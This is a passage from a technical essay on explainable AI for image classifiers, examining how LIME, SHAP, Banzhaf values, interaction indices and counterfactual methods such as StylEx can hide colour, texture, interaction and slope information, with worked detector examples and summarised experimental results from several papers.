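Even if the replaced regions were filled in perfectly, every perturbed image would still be a version of the same photograph. Each region comes from either the original picture or the baseline, so d regions and one baseline give 2ᵈ mixtures. If the photograph shows a wolf in profile under a bright sky, no mixture shows the wolf from the front, at dusk or with a wet coat, although the classifier will have to process such photographs too.

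Running more masks does not remove this limit. Running all 2ᵈ would fully describe the classifier's behaviour on these mixtures, but would reveal nothing about its behaviour on other pictures. Two classifiers with the same outputs on the mixtures get identical explanations from the same masks, even if their outputs are opposite for every other photograph in the dataset. Filling hidden regions with generated content adds some variety, as does computing Shapley values by averaging over hidden content from other pictures, but the visible regions always keep their original pixels.

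### Colour, texture or outline?

Suppose three classifiers recognise foxes, one by the fur's orange colour, one by its texture and one by the outline of the body. Each outputs 0.9 if its cue is present and 0.1 if it is absent, whatever the background. A photograph is divided into two regions, the fox's coat and the background. When the coat is hidden, the baseline replaces it with realistic scenery, so no cue remains.

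| Picture | Colour classifier | Texture classifier | Outline classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coat hidden | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Same fox, white fur | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same fox, smooth orange coat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Same fox, curled up | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Masking produces only the pictures in the top two rows. The coat's attribution is therefore 0.8 and the background's is 0 for all three classifiers, although their outputs for an arctic fox would differ.

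A different baseline can separate some of these cues. LIME's default mean-colour filling turns the coat into a flat orange patch, which keeps the colour and outline but loses the texture. The coat's attribution is then 0.8 for the texture classifier and 0 for the other two. Filling the coat with a greyscale copy of itself would test colour alone. But the user has to suspect that colour matters before choosing the greyscale filling, and these fillings can't change the pose or camera angle.

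### Measuring the gap between LIME's samples and real data

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's perturbed samples differ statistically from training data. They looked for data shift, a difference between the inputs, and label shift, a difference between the classifier's outputs on them. They compared samples using the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between a function's average values on the two samples, across a chosen family of functions. If this difference exceeds a threshold, the test rejects the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution.

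The tests covered 717 newsgroup posts and a sample of 200 ImageNet photographs classified by Inception V3. They compared each post's perturbed versions with its nearest neighbours in the training set. Finding neighbours among ImageNet's training images would have taken too much computing, so the tests compared each photograph's perturbed versions with random images from its predicted class. The table gives the share of tests that detected a shift.

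| Samples compared | Text, data shift | Text, label shift | Images, data shift | Images, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | over 99% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages make the image results look like stronger evidence than they are. A hundred copies of one photograph differ from a hundred different photographs even with nothing masked, so the test cannot distinguish unrealistic samples from samples that merely lack variety. Some label shift is also unavoidable, because random images of the predicted class mostly get high outputs for that class, while masking is useful only if it lowers the output for some copies.

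The discrepancy for images also rises from 6.56 with 50 samples to 65.32 with 500. This rise is almost exactly proportional to the number of samples, so it probably comes from how the statistic is scaled rather than from longer runs drifting further from the data.

Rahnama and Boström also measured fidelity as 1/(1 + the gap between the surrogate's output and the classifier's). Average fidelity was low for text and lower for images. A larger shift went with lower fidelity only in certain cases, so the experiment does not establish that the shift makes surrogates inaccurate. Rahnama and Boström suggested sampling from training examples near the example being explained instead of perturbing its features.

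### Drawing samples from the dataset

Zafar and Khan (2019) had already tried this in *DLIME*, using tables of patient data. DLIME divides the training set into clusters of similar patients, finds the cluster nearest to the patient in question and fits a linear surrogate to its members. Zafar and Khan ran DLIME and LIME ten times on one patient from each of three medical datasets. DLIME selected the same features for a given patient every time, because it has no random step. LIME's selections differed by an average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) of 0.09 to 0.58. DLIME used only two clusters per dataset, so its "local" surrogate may describe a large share of all patients. Zafar and Khan did not test it on images.

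Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019) object in *ALIME* that a classifier may have memorised its training examples, which would make its behaviour on them a poor guide to new cases. They keep LIME's artificial samples and use the dataset only to judge how close each one is to the case being explained. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and then reconstruct it, turns the samples and the case into short codes, and ALIME weights each sample by the distance between its code and the case's. On the same three medical datasets, ALIME's surrogates fitted better than LIME's and varied less. The paper does not test ALIME on images either, and the autoencoder would not add new poses or lighting because it only weights the samples.

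*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) generates new samples from the learned distribution of the data. For images, it encodes the picture with a variational autoencoder, shifts each number in the code by a small random amount and decodes the result. A handwritten 5 becomes other 5s and, with larger shifts, other digits. MeLIME then fits a linear surrogate to the pixels of these new images.

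The image test used MNIST digits and a network with 98% accuracy. For one randomly selected 5, the explanation for the class "nine" indicated that closing the top loop would make a 9 more likely. LIME with a black baseline cannot find this, because the gap in the loop is already black. But Botari and colleagues showed only this one digit and compared its explanation by eye with those from other methods, such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

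A surrogate needs features that mean the same thing in every sample. A column in a medical table always holds the same measurement. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so a given pixel usually belongs to the same part of the digit. But in two photographs of wolves, the same pixel may show an ear in one and the sky in the other.

Samples that match the data distribution also reproduce its accidental correlations, a problem that conditional Shapley values share. If every wolf in the dataset stands on snow, a surrogate fitted to such samples cannot show whether the classifier uses the wolf or the snow.

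In *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) fit a decision tree to the latent codes of generated images, so they don't have to match pixels between photographs. The method shows the user examples that stay in the same class, examples that change class, and a map of the areas responsible. They tested it on three image datasets with two classifiers.

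### Combining many local explanations

A user could also explain many images separately and look for a pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, a method for choosing which explanations to show. It scores each feature's importance as the square root of its total absolute weight across all explanations. It then selects explanations one at a time, each time choosing the one whose features not yet covered have the highest total importance.

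"Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier tests SP-LIME on two classifiers that separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One had 94.0% accuracy on test posts but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on details such as the header word "Posting". The other, trained on cleaned posts, had 88.6% accuracy on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers who saw explanations of six posts were good at picking the classifier that generalised better, and they did better when SP-LIME chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random. So for text, a few local explanations can reveal a general fault in a classifier.

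The word "posting" is the same feature in every document, but region 12 of one photograph does not correspond to region 12 of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing regions by properties such as colour, and left SP-LIME for images to future work. Matching by colour alone could group snow with clouds and white walls.

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *NormLime*, average the weights instead. If wᵢ is the weight of feature i in one explanation, the explanation contributes

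|wᵢ| × |wᵢ| / Σₖ|wₖ|,

so a weight counts for more if it dominates its explanation. A weight of 0.4 contributes 0.32 if the absolute weights total 0.5, and 0.08 if they total 2. The score for a class is the average contribution over images that the classifier assigns to that class, but it leaves out explanations in which the feature has zero weight. A pixel that matters greatly in one image can therefore outrank a pixel that matters moderately in all of them. A high score does not show that the classifier relies on the pixel in general.

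Ahern and colleagues did test NormLIME on images, again using MNIST digits with single pixels as features. They asked people which map best highlighted the pixels that distinguish a digit from the other nine. In 83 completed surveys, NormLIME received 939 of 1,660 votes and LIME received 438. People can answer that question without knowing anything about the classifier. In a second test, they removed the half of the pixels that NormLIME ranked lowest and retrained the network, and its errors did not increase. SHAP matched this result, and both SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME when 60% or more of the pixels were removed. Because the network is retrained, this test measures how useful the pixels are for the task, not how much the original network relied on them.

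### Explaining groups of similar cases

Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that LIME and Shapley values are not properly local even for a single prediction. One of their examples is a function that outputs X₁ + X₂ if X₆ is at most 0 and X₃ + X₄ otherwise, where all features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Consider a point with X₆ below 0, X₁ = 0.2 and X₃ = 0.8. The function does not use X₃ there. But if X₃ is revealed before X₆, there is an even chance that the function will use it, so the expected output rises by 0.4. If X₃ is revealed after X₆, the expected output does not change. The Shapley value of X₃ is the average of these two changes, 0.2. The same calculation gives X₁, which the function does use, a value of only 0.15.

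Their alternative, R-LOCO, fits one predictor with all the features, then another for each feature with that feature left out. It records how much each omission worsens the prediction for every data point, groups the points with similar results and averages within each group. On this function, R-LOCO identified 97% of the features in use, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for Shapley values. On a function built from products of features, R-LOCO identified 67%, and LIME and Shapley values each identified 44%.

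These benchmarks count only the features in the active formula as correct, which suits a method that groups points by how the function behaves. Shapley values measure something different, because they include what would happen if X₆ were unknown. The experiments used synthetic and tabular data, not images. Applying R-LOCO to photographs would again require features that correspond across images.

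### Changing one attribute at a time

Counterfactual explanations instead show how a classifier's output would change if the picture were different in some understandable way. Google researchers presented one such method, StylEx, in *Explaining in Style* (2021). It uses StyleGAN2, an image generator with many adjustable settings, some of which control a single visible property, such as pupil size.

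The researchers train a new generator for each classifier. An encoder turns an image into settings, and the generator rebuilds the image from them. Training penalises the generator if the classifier's output for the rebuilt image differs from its output for the original. A search then raises and lowers each setting on many images and selects the setting that changes the classifier's output most on average. It sets aside the images for which changing that setting has a large effect and repeats the process on the rest.

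StylEx's top attributes for a classifier of cats and dogs included an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or dropped ears. For a classifier that judges whether a face looks young or old, every participant who described the top attribute used the word "glasses". A mask could show that the eye area matters to a cat classifier, but not that larger pupils make "cat" less likely. StylEx can also represent colour and size, which a mask can't hide separately because they have no region of their own.

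To test whether the attributes account for decisions, the researchers changed up to ten of them in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the predicted class flipped. They repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | StylEx | Generator trained without the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
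| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |

The retinal result shows why an ordinary generator may not be enough. Without the classifier's influence, the generator produced only healthy-looking retinas, so it could not depict the signs of disease that the classifier used.

StylEx needs a large set of similar images and a generator trained for each classifier, whereas LIME needs only one picture and the classifier's outputs. Changing ten attributes did not flip the classifier's decision for most cat and dog images, and flipping 94% of them took 40 attributes. The search selects attributes by their average effect, so it can miss one that raises the output in some images and lowers it in others. If two properties usually occur together in the training images, one setting may change both, leaving it unclear which one affected the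 output, as with a mask over the fox's coat.

Newer counterfactual methods use diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise step by step. Using a pretrained diffusion model can make it unnecessary to train a generator for every classifier, but the model's edits can still reflect coincidences in its own training data.

### Is a local account enough?

Defenders of LIME and SHAP can reply that the methods are meant only to explain one prediction at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues said from the start that a feature can matter locally without mattering globally, and vice versa. In the StylEx experiments, for example, the attributes that most affected the perceived age of one face were not those with the largest average effect across the dataset.

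This reply is sound if the question is which parts of one photograph the output depended on, relative to a given baseline. A doctor who wants to know whether a network used the lesion or the ruler beside it in one scan does not need pictures of other patients. But the fox example also concerns a single photograph, and masking still cannot show whether the classifier responded to the coat's colour, texture or outline. That limit comes from the choice of perturbations, so saying that the explanation is local does not address it.

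The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a spurious cue in general. Participants in the husky experiment, which is sometimes taken as evidence that LIME can settle this, saw only ten photographs. The classifier got two of them wrong: it labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". Unlike ordinary wolf photographs, these two helped viewers distinguish the effect of the animal from that of the background, and 12 of the 27 students had mentioned snow before seeing any explanation. The classifier also responded to light backgrounds without snow, which a highlighted patch of snow cannot reveal.

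The number of explanations matters too. If a cue drives the decision in 5% of images, ten randomly chosen images have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and 60 images have a 95% chance. This assumes that the images represent those the classifier will process in use, and that each explanation reveals the cue whenever it drives the decision.

Once an explanation suggests that a classifier relies on a particular cue, researchers can test this directly on new photographs, without using an explanation method. For example, if they suspect that the classifier identifies wolves by the snow around them, they can collect photographs of wolves on grass and huskies on snow and count the errors.

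## What do Shapley values hide when image regions work together?

LIME and SHAP give each region of a photograph one number. When regions affect the output jointly, classifiers that respond quite differently to changes in the photograph can have identical numbers, even if the baseline is perfect and every possible mask is tested.

SHAP works on any classifier, additive or not, because the Shapley formula requires only a value function. The word "additive" in SHAP's name describes the explanation, which is a sum of one score per region. The additivity axiom does not restrict the classifier either, because it concerns sums of games (value functions), each of which can come from a highly non-linear network.

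Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games has little meaning in this setting, and they cite game theorists who call the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without the axiom, other rules become possible, such as giving an equal share to every feature that ever affects the output. That rule would be useless for a linear model because a feature with a tiny effect would score as much as one with a huge effect. Kumar and colleagues argue that when the model is not additive, Shapley values can be just as uninformative about how changing a feature affects the output.

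### Three detectors and their scores

Suppose a picture has two regions, A and B, both visible in the original. Three detectors respond to them in different ways:

- The "both" detector outputs 1 only if A and B are both visible, like a bicycle detector that needs two wheels.
- The "either" detector outputs 1 if at least one of them is visible, like a dog detector applied to a picture of two dogs.
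- The "exactly one" detector outputs 1 if one is visible and the other is hidden, like a detector of lone birds applied to a picture of two birds.

| A | B | Both | Either | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shown | hidden | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| hidden | shown | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| shown | shown | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the "both" detector, the first region to appear adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. With "either", the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each value is again 1/2. With "exactly one", the first raises the output to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0, so each value is 0.

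The bicycle and dog detectors therefore have the same SHAP explanation, although covering one region switches off only the bicycle detector. The half-hidden bird produced the same tie when inpainting replaced a black baseline, but here the baseline is fixed and the detectors differ. SHAP gives both birds a score of zero for the lone-bird detector, which suggests that neither matters, although covering either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

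### Why LIME gives the same scores

LIME with equally weighted masks also gives scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With "exactly one", the output averages 1/2 whether region A is shown or hidden, so A scores 0.

These scores are Banzhaf values, named after John Banzhaf, who published an analysis of weighted voting in 1965. The Banzhaf value of region i is

ψᵢ = (1/2ᵈ⁻¹) × Σ_S [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. Every set of other regions counts equally, whereas the Shapley value gives equal total weight to every set size. With two regions the two rules coincide. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that an unweighted linear fit over all masks always has the Banzhaf values as its coefficients. It also gives the constant term of the fit, which is the average output minus half the sum of the scores.

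This constant contains a clue that the region scores lack. Adding it to the scores gives the surrogate's prediction for the original picture.

| | Both | Either | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME score of each region | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R² | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Surrogate's prediction for the original | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Detector's output for the original | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A user can tell "both" from "either" by comparing the last two rows, because the surrogate's prediction is too low for "both" and too high for "either". R² is the same for these two detectors, but it does show that the fit for "exactly one" is worthless. Users can't make this comparison with SHAP, because its explanation matches the classifier exactly on the original and baseline pictures.

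LIME's locality weights could also distinguish the "both" detector from the "either" detector. In a picture with only two regions, the default weights would almost ignore the fully hidden picture, so each region would score nearly 1 for "both" and nearly 0 for "either". But in a picture with 50 regions, of which only A and B matter, most masks have similar weights, so the scores for A and B are about 0.52 for "both" and 0.48 for "either". Sampling noise could easily hide that difference.

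No choice of weights can fully solve the problem. With two image regions, the classifier has four outputs, one for each combination of visible and hidden regions, but the explanation has only three numbers, a constant and a score for each region.

### How joint effects disappear into the scores

The missing number is the interaction between A and B,

m(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing),

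where v is the output when only the listed regions are visible. It measures how far the joint effect of the two regions differs from the sum of their separate effects. The same kind of calculation gives a term for every set of regions, and these terms add up to the value function. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, describe how Shapley values combine the terms. A region receives its own term in full, half of every pair term that includes it, a third of every triple term, and so on:

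φᵢ = Σ m(S) / |S|, over all sets S that contain i.

| | Both | Either | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term for A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Term for B alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction of A and B | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Shapley value of each region | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The positive interaction means the regions need each other, and the negative interaction of −1 means each makes the other redundant. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that individual Shapley values cannot show whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions. They add that a feature can score zero even when it takes part in several interactions with opposite signs.

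Kumar and colleagues describe a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero, so the whole output comes from a single interaction. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero. Only the full set of features therefore has a nonzero value, and each feature scores f(x)/d, regardless of the feature's own value. For the features 0.1, 2 and 10, the output is 2 and each feature scores 0.67. Yet raising the first feature by 1 would add 20 to the output, while raising the third by 1 would add only 0.2. The equal scores are still defensible as a comparison with the average, because resetting any feature to zero makes the output zero.

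That defence does not apply to an example in *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023). The model computes x₁ + 2x₂x₃, again with independent features that average zero. At the point (1, 1, 1), the output is 3. The first feature contributes 1 by itself, and the other two split their joint contribution of 2, so all three have a Shapley value of 1. But resetting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, while resetting either x₂ or x₃ lowers it by 2. The Shapley values are the same if the three features are mask entries for image regions, with 1 for shown and 0 for hidden.

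Equal splitting also makes scores depend on the segmentation, because the p regions of the shape detector score 1/p each. Suppose a wolf classifier's output rises by 0.6 when the whole muzzle is visible and by 0.15 when the snow is visible. If the muzzle is one region, it scores 0.6 and outranks the snow. If the segmentation algorithm cuts the muzzle into five regions, each scores 0.12 and the snow ranks first, although hiding any part of the muzzle still lowers the output by 0.6. The five scores still sum to 0.6, but the user cannot tell from the scores which ones to add.

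### How far are image classifiers from additive?

Shapley values lose nothing when a model has no interactions. Such a model, called a generalised additive model (GAM), is a sum of one function per feature, and each function can be nonlinear. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that Shapley values computed with the marginal value function recover these functions exactly, even when the features are correlated.

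Earlier papers had proved that Shapley values fail in particular settings. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, trace such failures to a common cause, interactions. They prove that Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about which model in a class is in use if and only if no model in the class has interactions. The theorem, which uses the conditional value function, does not imply that every Shapley value for a model with interactions is misleading. For example, the scores separate "both" from "exactly one", even though they cannot separate "both" from "either".

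Enouen and Liu turn the result into a practical check. A user trains an additive model on the same data, and if it matches the original model's accuracy or predictions, SHAP is generally trustworthy in that case. They tried this on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, classifying the birds into either 200 species or 37 families. The additive models used the ResNet design, but each term could depend only on one patch of the picture or on a small square of patches.

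| Model | Accuracy, species | Accuracy, families |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Sum over single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| Sum over squares of 2 × 2 patches | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| Sum over squares of 3 × 3 patches | 46.8% | 66.8% |

Going from squares of four patches to squares of nine barely helped the bird models, which remained far behind. Enouen and Liu infer that closing the remaining gap requires interactions between distant patches or among more patches, although they allow that a better additive design might narrow it. On a table of forest data, by contrast, adding a few low-order interactions raised an additive model's accuracy from 72.4% to 82.2%, above a neural network's 80.4%.

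The bird results are good evidence that combinations of patches matter for recognising species, but weaker evidence about the error in any one SHAP explanation. An additive model must use the same function for a patch in every photograph, whereas SHAP scores each photograph separately and can give the same patch a different score in a different context. A classifier could therefore respond almost additively when parts of one photograph are masked, even though no additive model fits the whole dataset.

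A classifier can also pass this check and still rely on interactions. In experiments on tabular data, Bordt and von Luxburg found that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case according to the most similar training cases, relied heavily on interactions but tended to be less accurate than an additive model. Judged by accuracy alone, SHAP would seem suitable for that classifier, but its scores would not show the interactions. Comparing the two models' predictions case by case is a stricter test. Even an exact match may not be enough for conditional SHAP, because Enouen and Liu also prove that correlated inputs can create interactions in its value function even when the model itself is additive. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are usually correlated, so this can affect image classifiers.

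### Is an equal split a fair answer?

Defenders can reply that Shapley values are meant to divide credit and that they do this correctly. The two wheels play identical roles in the bicycle detector, as do the two dogs in the dog detector, so any rule that treats identical regions alike and divides a total of 1 between them must give each 1/2. On this view, it is a mistake to read the scores as predictions of what would happen if someone covered a region.

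Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question whether credit needs to be divided among features at all. They see no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, since it is not clear that a feature with ten times the score of another is ten times as important. They prefer LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), which measures the increase in prediction error when a feature is dropped. Their paper concerns feature importance across a whole population, but the meaning of a Shapley value is just as unclear for one image.

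The nearest equivalent for a single picture is the leave-one-out score, the drop in output when one region is removed from the original. This score is easy to interpret and distinguishes the three detectors, because each region scores 1 for "both", 0 for "either" and −1 for "exactly one". But a score of 0 for each of two dogs would suggest that the dog detector responds to neither. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values each correspond to LIME's regression with particular weights on the masks. Switching between them changes which joint effects the explanation hides.

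It would help to report two numbers for each region: its effect when added to the baseline picture and its effect when removed from the original. These are 0 and 1 if the detector needs both of two regions, and 1 and 0 if either is enough. For 50 regions, this takes only 102 classifier runs. However, if a detector needs any two of three regions, both numbers are 0 for every region, because one region is never enough and losing one never matters. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, because they also average over masks that show just one of the other regions, where adding a second triggers the detector.

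Kumar and colleagues illustrate the limits of dividing credit with a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people tend to name the temperature as the cause, because the wings would still have grown if one mutation had been missing, but not at other temperatures. The Shapley values also rank temperature first, with 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. But a reader cannot tell from these values that the temperature is indispensable and each mutation is replaceable, which is why people name the temperature.

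### Reporting interactions separately

The other common reply is that an explanation can include interactions as well as individual scores. For the three detectors, the terms for A, B and the pair are 0, 0 and +1 for "both", 1, 1 and −1 for "either", and 1, 1 and −2 for "exactly one". These terms reproduce every output.

With more regions, the interaction of A and B can depend on what else is visible. The Shapley interaction index therefore averages it over all sets T of the other regions:

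Δ(A, B) = Σ_T [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ {A, B}) − v(T ∪ {A}) − v(T ∪ {B}) + v(T) ].

Shapley interaction values combine these pair scores with individual ones. A region's individual score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores, so all the scores still add up to the change in output. Bordt and von Luxburg extend this to n-Shapley values, which cover all groups of up to n features. Setting n to 1 gives ordinary Shapley values, setting it to 2 gives Shapley interaction values, and setting it to the number of features gives a term for every group.

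Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the regression instead. They keep KernelSHAP's weights, add a term for every pair of regions, or for every group up to a chosen size, and find the best fit. Once interactions are included, the usual Shapley axioms no longer determine a single set of scores. Tsai and colleagues prove that the axioms do if the scores must also come from a weighted regression of this kind.

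The same problem returns when the classifier has interactions among more regions than the explanation allows. For example, a detector that needs three regions has only one non-zero term, which belongs to the triple, so an explanation limited to pairs has to assign that effect to pairs and single regions. Shapley interaction values and Faith-Shap both give each pair +1/2 and each single region −1/6. These scores correctly add up to 1, but each region gets a negative score even though it never lowers the output. The Shapley–Taylor index instead gives each pair 1/3 and each region 0. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that Faith-Shap with groups of up to k features can settle every hypothesis only if the models have no interactions among more than k features.

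Different indices can give the same interaction opposite signs. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for up to 11 people. Each person adds 1 unit to the result and each pair subtracts 0.1 through poor cooperation, but one person working alone produces nothing. The table gives the scores when the explanation includes pairs.

| Method | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
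| Faith-Banzhaf (equal weights) | 1.08 | −0.113 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 0.1 |

The regression methods come close to the intended values of 1 and −0.1. The Shapley–Taylor index gives pairs a positive score because it scores each person only on what that person produces alone, which is zero, and distributes the entire result among the pairs. Tsai and colleagues chose this example to show the advantages of their method, but it also shows that the value of an interaction between two regions depends on which index the user chooses.

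Reporting interactions also makes an explanation much longer. A picture with 50 regions has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A user can take in 50 shaded regions at a glance, but not 1,225 lines between them. Interactions within larger groups are also harder to estimate. In tests with an artificial checkerboard function, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but could only establish that a seven-way one existed. With too few samples, the estimates contained lower-order effects that were not there.

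### Interaction scores on image models

Most recent tests on images use models such as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, a method for explaining these models. FIxLIP masks patches of the picture and pieces of the caption (both called tokens), then fits a regression with a score for every token and every pair of tokens. In the Banzhaf version, the user sets the probability that each token stays visible. A value above 0.5 favours masked pictures closer to the original.

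One of their tests joins four ImageNet photographs into one picture and pairs it with a caption that names between one and four of the objects. An explanation does well if it links each word positively to the quarter that contains the object it names and negatively to the other quarters. The table shows the average share of scores that were correct in this sense, over 500 inputs. Random scores would get 0.25.

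| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| XCLIP, word–patch pairs only | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Single scores are almost bound to fail this test, because a patch has only one Shapley value, which cannot both link it to "dog" and separate it from "car". Baniecki and colleagues call the test a sanity check, and it does show that explaining a match between words and a picture requires interactions. It provides less evidence about ordinary classifiers, because the interactions it tests are between a word and a patch, not between two regions of the picture.

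A second test is more relevant to those classifiers. Baniecki and colleagues used each explanation to choose which tokens to remove from 1,000 captioned photographs, and FIxLIP predicted the most and least important sets better than the other methods. XCLIP, the best method for captions with several objects, ranked tokens poorly in this test. They suggest this is because XCLIP leaves out the effects of individual tokens and of pairs within the picture or within the caption. FIxLIP's accuracy fell when the pictures had more patches.

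Interaction scores can also expose a specific fault. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction was between the text token "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". A heat map of single scores could have highlighted both without showing that CLIP had connected them.

With 196 patches and 30 text tokens, FIxLIP would need 25,425 pair scores. Baniecki and colleagues therefore suggest computing single scores first and then examining pairs only among the top tokens. Keeping 72 tokens, for example, leaves 2,556 pairs. This shortcut can discard the pairs that interaction scores are meant to reveal. The two birds in the "exactly one" detector have single scores of zero, so they would be dropped before any pairs were examined.

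Newer methods estimate interaction scores with less computation. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and calculate the trees' interactions exactly. Their method had lower errors than earlier estimators across 54 datasets, including image datasets, and they explained one prediction of the image–text model SigLIP-2 with 2,048 model runs. They can also correct for differences between the trees and the model, but the correction gets noisier as group size grows. With 50 regions, the bound on its variance is 50 times as high for triples as for pairs. The reported errors measure distance from the exact value of the chosen index, so a small error does not show which index describes the model best.

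*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) makes the results easier to read by explaining one score at a time. It treats a region's attribution as the payoff of a new game in which the other regions are the players. This splits the attribution into the region's effect on its own and the influence of each of the others. For region A, the split is 0 + 1/2 with the "both" detector, 1 − 1/2 with "either" and 1 − 1 with "exactly one", so the three detectors can again be told apart. In a picture with 50 regions, a user interested in one region has to read 50 numbers instead of 1,225. But the influence of another region can still combine pair effects with those of larger groups.

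### Scoring regions as a group

Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, avoids splitting joint effects by grouping features that interact and giving each group a single score. For x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), x₁ scores 1 and the group of x₂ and x₃ scores 2. Grouping also solves the segmentation problem for the wolf's muzzle, because its five regions would form one group with a score of 0.6 and rank above the snow.

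To find the groups, the algorithm takes one feature and tests whether its effect changes when all the remaining features are present. If it does, the algorithm splits the remaining features in half and tests each half, repeating this until it finds the individual features responsible. This takes on the order of n log n steps for n features, so the algorithm does not have to test every possible group.

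A group score still doesn't show how the members work together. For the three detectors, A and B form one group, which scores 1 for "both", 1 for "either" and 0 for "exactly one". The method also joins features that are linked only through others, so if A interacts with B and B interacts with C, all three form one group. In a deep network, nearly every region may interact slightly with some other region, so the grouping depends on how large an interaction must be for the algorithm to count it. If the threshold is too low, the whole picture becomes one group, and its score is the output for the original minus the output for the baseline.

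## Can attribution scores predict how the classifier would respond to a change?

Users often take a positive score to mean that more of a feature would raise the output. This can be wrong even for a model with a single feature, which leaves nothing to interact with. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where the input X follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). With only one feature, the Shapley value is simply the output minus the average output. The average is

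E[f(X)] = 2 − E[(X − 1)²] = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0.

At x = 1 the model gives its highest possible output, 2, so the score is 2. Raising x to 2 lowers the output to 1, but a person who wants a higher output might see the score and decide to raise x.

The score correctly explains why the output is 2 when the average is 0, but it compares the input with a baseline and contains no information about the slope at x = 1. Kumar and colleagues add that using a desirable case as the baseline does not solve the problem, because when there are several features, the Shapley formula averages the effect of changing one input to match that case with the effects of many other changes.

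### One score, opposite behaviours

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask how much a user can learn about a model's behaviour near an input from attribution scores. They treat this as a hypothesis test about what happens to the output when one feature changes by at most δ and the others stay fixed. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with a pixel's brightness, and the alternative that it falls. The user decides from the scores alone whether to reject the null hypothesis.

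Specificity is the chance of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is calculated for the least favourable model that fits that hypothesis. A test that ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, so the two add up to 1, compared with 2 for a perfect test.

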